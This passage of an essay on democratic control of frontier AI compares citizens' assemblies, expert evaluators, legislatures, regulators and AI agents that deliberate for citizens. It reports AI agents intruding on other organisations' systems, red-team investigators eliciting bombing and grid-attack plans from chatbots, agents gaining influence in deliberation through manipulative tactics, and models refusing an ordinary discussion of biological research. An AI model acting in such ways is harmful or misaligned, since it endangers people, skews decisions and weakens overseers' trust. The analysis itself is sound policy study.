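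The infrastructure for the first stage exists. Landemore notes that in 2025 an AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in 159 countries within a week. But people who use chatbots and choose to reply are not a random sample. Even a billion users would not correct for this self-selection, just as 37,000 feedback forms did not correct for it in *GM Nation?*. Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy and relies on the slower stages to correct this.

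The result would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners cite against violators. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or favourable terms for buying chips. These pressures seem too weak to restrain a government that believes it is about to win, at least in the few years Landemore thinks may be left. The Universal Declaration took decades to become influential.

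### Campaigns for a place in official talks

Other campaigners want to include citizens in existing negotiations between governments. Davies (2024), in *OpenGovHub discussion*, introduced a paper with five options for global citizen deliberation on AI. A coalition called the Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global deliberation to feed into international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. In July 2026, the coalition launched a white paper and sent recommendations for the next round of the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. By September, it was running workshops to design a toolkit for communities to hold their own assemblies.

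This approach requires less of governments than Landemore and Tang's, since negotiators could hear the citizens without promising them any power, but it may also have less effect. Community assemblies can report how AI affects work or schools in places that diplomats rarely visit, much as the Cumbrian farmers could have told scientists about their sheep. It is less clear what the assemblies would add to a negotiation about testing frontier models, unless someone gave them the evidence and a specific question.

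National citizens' assemblies would have a clearer audience. A committee of Ireland's parliament has called for one on AI, and Irish politicians have acted on an assembly's advice before. In 2017 an assembly recommended legalizing abortion, and the following year voters removed the constitutional ban in a referendum. A report described by the University of Edinburgh urges the British government to create a permanent assembly on AI and society. Either assembly could advise a parliament on AI in hospitals, schools and welfare offices. But the European Commission, not Ireland, enforces the EU's rules on the most powerful general-purpose models, so an Irish assembly could influence the release of a frontier model only indirectly.

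Companies say they want democratic decisions too. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says the pace of AI should not be up to any one lab, company or special interest group. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a few executives and officials still decide in private. Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. The poll shows considerable demand for caution, but respondents didn't have to say which models to pause or what would count as a safeguard.

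### Whether to release a model

Suppose a company wants to release a new model, and evaluators report that it may help people make a biological weapon. Somebody must decide whether to allow the release, restrict it or stop it. Parts of that decision are technical, parts concern values, and some are both:

| Question | What answering it requires |
|---|---|
| Can the model give correct help with the hardest steps? | Testing by specialists |
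| How much does it add to search engines and older models? | Testing against a comparison group |
| How easily can people get round its safeguards? | Testing by skilled attackers |
| How much extra risk is acceptable in return for better medical research? | A judgement about values |
| May the company check the identity of everyone who asks about viruses? | A judgement about values, with some facts about how well checks work |
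| How much help is too much? | Both |
| What should happen if the tests are inconclusive? | Both |

Suppose evaluators estimate that releasing the model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. That is an average of 100 deaths a year. If the model's help with medical research would save 1,000 lives a year, a person who cares only about the average should allow the release. Someone else might refuse, because an epidemic would do harm beyond the deaths or because the people at risk would not be the ones who benefit. They can make this choice without knowing any virology, but they need to know that the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

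Austin quotes Altman as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. This is a reasonable position, but knowing how to build a model doesn't make someone better qualified to hold it.

Responsibility for setting thresholds is harder to divide between experts and citizens. A rule might forbid any model that doubles a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus. Doubling adds far less risk if the chance rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 than if it rises from 20% to 40%. Citizens who chose this threshold without knowing the starting chance would not know how much risk they had accepted, but if evaluators chose it alone, they would be settling a question of values while appearing only to measure risk. In a sensible procedure, evaluators would describe what several thresholds would mean in practice, citizens would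 choose one, and evaluators would then say whether any test could detect a breach of it.

A test often could not settle whether a model would help novices do dangerous laboratory work. In a hypothetical trial, 100 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with the model's help, and another 100 attempt it with only the internet. Ten succeed in the first group and five in the second. The usual margin of error around that five-point difference runs from about 2 points worse to 12 points better, so the model may make no difference, or it may more than triple the success rate. Evaluators could run a bigger trial, but they could not say which was true until it finished. They would also have to judge whether success at a harmless task predicts success with a dangerous virus.

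When a test is inconclusive, the model can be released if the government must prove it dangerous, but not if the company must prove it safe. The Cambridge board put the burden of proof on the universities. In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide for itself what to do when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for help with such weapons. It released the model with stronger protections as a precaution, but a company under more commercial pressure could have taken the same result as grounds to release the model without them.

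To help set the rule, citizens would need enough technical literacy to understand what a comparison group is for, why "no clear difference" does not mean "no difference", and that a company can't recall a model once it has published the weights. The mock jurors who worked out that a half-brother's DNA would not match learned something similarly difficult in an hour. But they did worse on the point that the experts disputed, and experts are likely to disagree here too.

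### Disagreement and poor measurements

Experts disagree about how dangerous current models are, so critics argue that a panel would only be choosing which expert to believe. Questioning experts in front of one another, as the Cambridge board did, helps expose weak claims but may make people doubt sound ones. Organisers could also borrow a method from English civil courts, where a judge can order opposing experts to meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, where they disagree and why. A panel could use a joint statement by evaluators to see whether their disagreement was about a test result, how attackers behave or only how much risk to accept. Citizens could settle the question of how much risk to accept themselves, and could write a rule for the other disagreements that applied until better evidence arrived.

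Poor measurement is a more serious problem. The evaluator METR reported its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. On METR's largely software tasks, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. As models improve, evaluators need longer and harder tasks, which take more time to write and to try out on people, so results are more likely to be late or uncertain.

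An assembly could decide in advance what should happen when evaluators' tests are inconclusive. This would work well if few tests were inconclusive, but if most were, the rule would decide almost every release, and members would in effect have voted for a general halt or a general permission without meaning to. Organisers should therefore tell members how often evaluators expect inconclusive results, and bring the rule back to a panel if that frequency changes.

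### Events that move faster than assemblies

*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites another METR finding, that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI does more of the work. If recruiting an assembly, briefing it and publishing its report takes nine months, METR's general doubling time implies that models will by then handle tasks almost six times as long, and a recommendation about a particular model would be useless.

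Defenders can reply that assemblies should set values beforehand, review conduct afterwards, and leave particular models and incidents to specialists. Hendrix notes that in 2026 AI agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems. An assembly could not have worked out how the agents got in, but it could have decided earlier whether companies may test agents on the open internet and how soon they must tell the people affected. It could later judge whether a company had kept to those rules.

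This division of labour is convincing for ordinary incidents, but less so for new dangers. Officials can't rely on a rule about biological weapons when they face a danger nobody on the panel imagined, and the Cambridge board's focus on accidents shows how easily a panel can overlook one. Officials would then have to use their own judgement and justify their decisions later. Assemblies could make those decisions less arbitrary by limiting emergency powers in advance, for example by having any ban on a model expire after 60 days unless the legislature renewed it.

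### Evidence that citizens may not see

A full report on biological tests could be dangerous. If evaluators published which steps a model had helped with and which prompts had worked, they would give instructions to the people they were trying to stop. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and governments want to protect intelligence about foreign laboratories.

Citizens don't need most of these details to make the decision described above. They need to know how large each group in the trial was, how many people succeeded, how realistic the task was and how confident the evaluators are. Nobody could learn how to make a virus from this information. Similarly, in American trials that involve state secrets, a judge can let the government replace a classified document with a summary, as long as the defendant can still mount a fair defence.

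The weak point is the panel's reliance on whoever writes the summary. An official who wanted a model released could leave out an awkward result without the panel ever knowing. The panel could reduce this risk by choosing a few specialists of its own, with security clearance, to read everything and certify that the summary was fair. Members would still have to trust these specialists, but they would have picked them and could question them. Lafont's objection to deference would still apply, because the public would be trusting a panel that was itself trusting specialists.

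Companies' control of information is harder to deal with. Evaluators have employee-like access to Anthropic and OpenAI only because the companies promised it, and a company can withdraw that promise when the findings become inconvenient. Companies also know about unreleased models that outsiders may not know exist. Sometimes even the developer lacks the information needed. Kornbluh quotes Anthropic warning investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". A citizens' assembly has no power to search an office or demand a document, so only a legislature can solve the problem of company control, by giving evaluators a legal right to inspect.

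The Knight First Amendment Institute adds that AI companies have funded democracy research inspired by lotteries and deliberation. Landemore advised one such programme at OpenAI in 2023, which paid ten teams to test ways of gathering public input. She says it never led to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support. Funding this research gives companies an easy way to appear democratic while still making the decisions themselves, though it does not make the method wrong.

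### Legislators and their advisers

Elected legislators are the obvious alternative to a citizens' assembly. They can pass binding laws and demand evidence, and voters can remove them. Most legislators know little about how AI works, so they too need institutions that make up for their lack of technical literacy.

The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from the early 1970s until 1995. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. Its staff of fewer than 200 people wrote about 750 reports, with help from outside panels of experts and interested groups. The reports usually explained what each policy would do without recommending one, which left the value judgments to the politicians.

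The office also showed how expert advisers can work with secret information. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became defence secretary, examined for the office whether lasers and similar weapons could protect the country from nuclear missiles. He had access to classified studies and wrote a public paper, which concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to be a basis for policy. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office stood by it after outside reviewers supported Carter. A legislature could get a similar public summary of secret AI tests.

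The Office of Technology Assessment's weaknesses matter for AI as well. Its major reports often took more than a year. Congress could also close the office, and did so in 1995, even though its budget was only about $22 million a year. A new Republican majority was cutting spending, and some members thought the office slow or biased. An adviser that annoys politicians needs more protection from them than the office got from its board, which had equal numbers from both parties.

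Congress still has the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government. According to Kornbluh, the office reported in November 2026 on investigators who posed as attackers and asked four leading chatbots for help. The chatbots supplied usable plans for bombing a target and for attacking the power grid, each in under 12 hours. Legislators can understand this finding without knowing how a chatbot works, but to decide what to do about it, they would also need to know how long the same investigators would have taken with a search engine.

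Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would create something stronger than an adviser. *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the publication Transformer, compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in ways that would affect the biological decision:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have a lot of freedom to decide how much danger is too much.
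- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This comes closest to making the company prove its case.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies, which addresses the control of information most directly. It could also limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

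If METR's doubling time held for those 18 months, the tasks models could complete would be 32 times as long by the time the rules took effect. Legislatures, like citizens' assemblies, are therefore slow compared with AI progress. Of these bodies, only a permanent regulator could respond within days.

A regulator could still decide how much risk is acceptable without anyone noticing, simply by writing a threshold. It would also sit in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. Kornbluh points out that the government's existing AI testing centre, in the same department, has already changed its name twice. Congress could let a citizens' assembly recommend the thresholds, require the regulator to explain publicly any departure from them, and keep the power to overrule both. The regulator would then provide speed and technical skill, citizens would judge the risk,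 and voters would know who was responsible. None of the cases in earlier sections tested an arrangement like this, so how well the parts would work together is a guess.

### AI agents that stand in for citizens

Some researchers hope to avoid the limits of assemblies by having software deliberate on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that interview a person and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. The researchers, who are affiliated with Google DeepMind, think such agents could join many more discussions than people have time for, including those that are technical or rely on secret information.

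In their main experiment, 746 Americans divided budgets among priorities in AI safety. Each person took part in three ways, in random order:

- In direct discussion, the person debated with four AI agents that were playing other people.
- With a pluralistic agent, the person gave an interview and the agent did the debating.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the person and wrote the budget without any debate.

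Asked to compare the three processes, participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the pluralistic agents and 6.1 for the single AI. On these ratings, the agents recovered about half of the difference between the single AI and direct discussion (0.8 of 1.5 points). Anthis and colleagues report 68% for satisfaction, based on a separate questionnaire. For perceived fairness, the agents recovered 82% of the difference.

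No participant discussed anything with another person, so the experiment did not compare agents with a citizens' assembly. Respondents were evenly split on whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other humans. People can be satisfied with a representative who is wrong, and the researchers did not test whether anyone had learned about AI safety or whether the budgets were sensible.

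Another experiment used 5,947 discussions among agents that represented simulated people. To see who had the most influence, the researchers compared each simulated person's preferred budget with the group's final one:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

For example, if a person wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 across four priorities and the group chooses 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80. People had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, to cooperate less or to state the numbers they wanted. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude rather than one of four rival models.

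That is a serious problem for oversight of frontier AI, because anyone who learns these tricks gains influence over everyone who doesn't. Eighty percent of the human participants said they were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation. Limiting how much each agent may say might help, but the choice of model would still matter. A global assembly is supposed to reassure rival governments, and China would be unlikely to accept a result that depended on which American company's model represented its citizens.

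Agents may also agree too easily. In 1,000 earlier discussions, agents representing simulated people drafted rules for large groups of AI agents, and every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The Snohomish assembly could not get 80% of its members to agree about replacing county workers, and the council learned something important about the cost from that failure. The council would have missed this if the process had smoothed over the conflict.

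The experiments did not test secret information or advanced technical subjects, two of the main reasons for wanting such agents. Even on ordinary topics, the researchers had to drop 53 discussions because models refused to discuss biological research. If an agent did see secret test results, the person it represented could not check whether it had argued well. That person would be trusting software from a company that might have a stake in the decision, whereas a human specialist with security clearance could at least answer questions and be fired for misleading them.

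The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* reports that Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels object to simulations that replace real participation with an algorithm's version of what citizens would say. Designs that keep people involved partly answer this objection. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes Habermolt, a system from Singapore whose users can read what their agent said and correct it at any time. It also describes a citizens' assembly on climate policy in Seoul, where 50 randomly chosen residents deliberated for themselves. AI helped people outside the assembly submit opinions and summarised them for the members. The Seoul design seems a better use of AI because it connected the members to the wider public and left the judgement to people who had studied the issue.

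AI could also help members understand the evidence. A member who was too embarrassed to ask an expert what a comparison group is could ask a chatbot repeatedly. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) asks how AI can strengthen people's capacity to deliberate, which is a better test than whether they enjoyed using it. For the biological decision, organisers could check whether members who had used a chatbot were better at explaining what an inconclusive trial does and does not rule out. They should not rely on a model from the company that wants the release, and using several models may not be enough. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist which found that 25 leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries, in some cases more secular or individualist than any society. Those values could easily influence a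 model's explanation of how much risk other people find acceptable.
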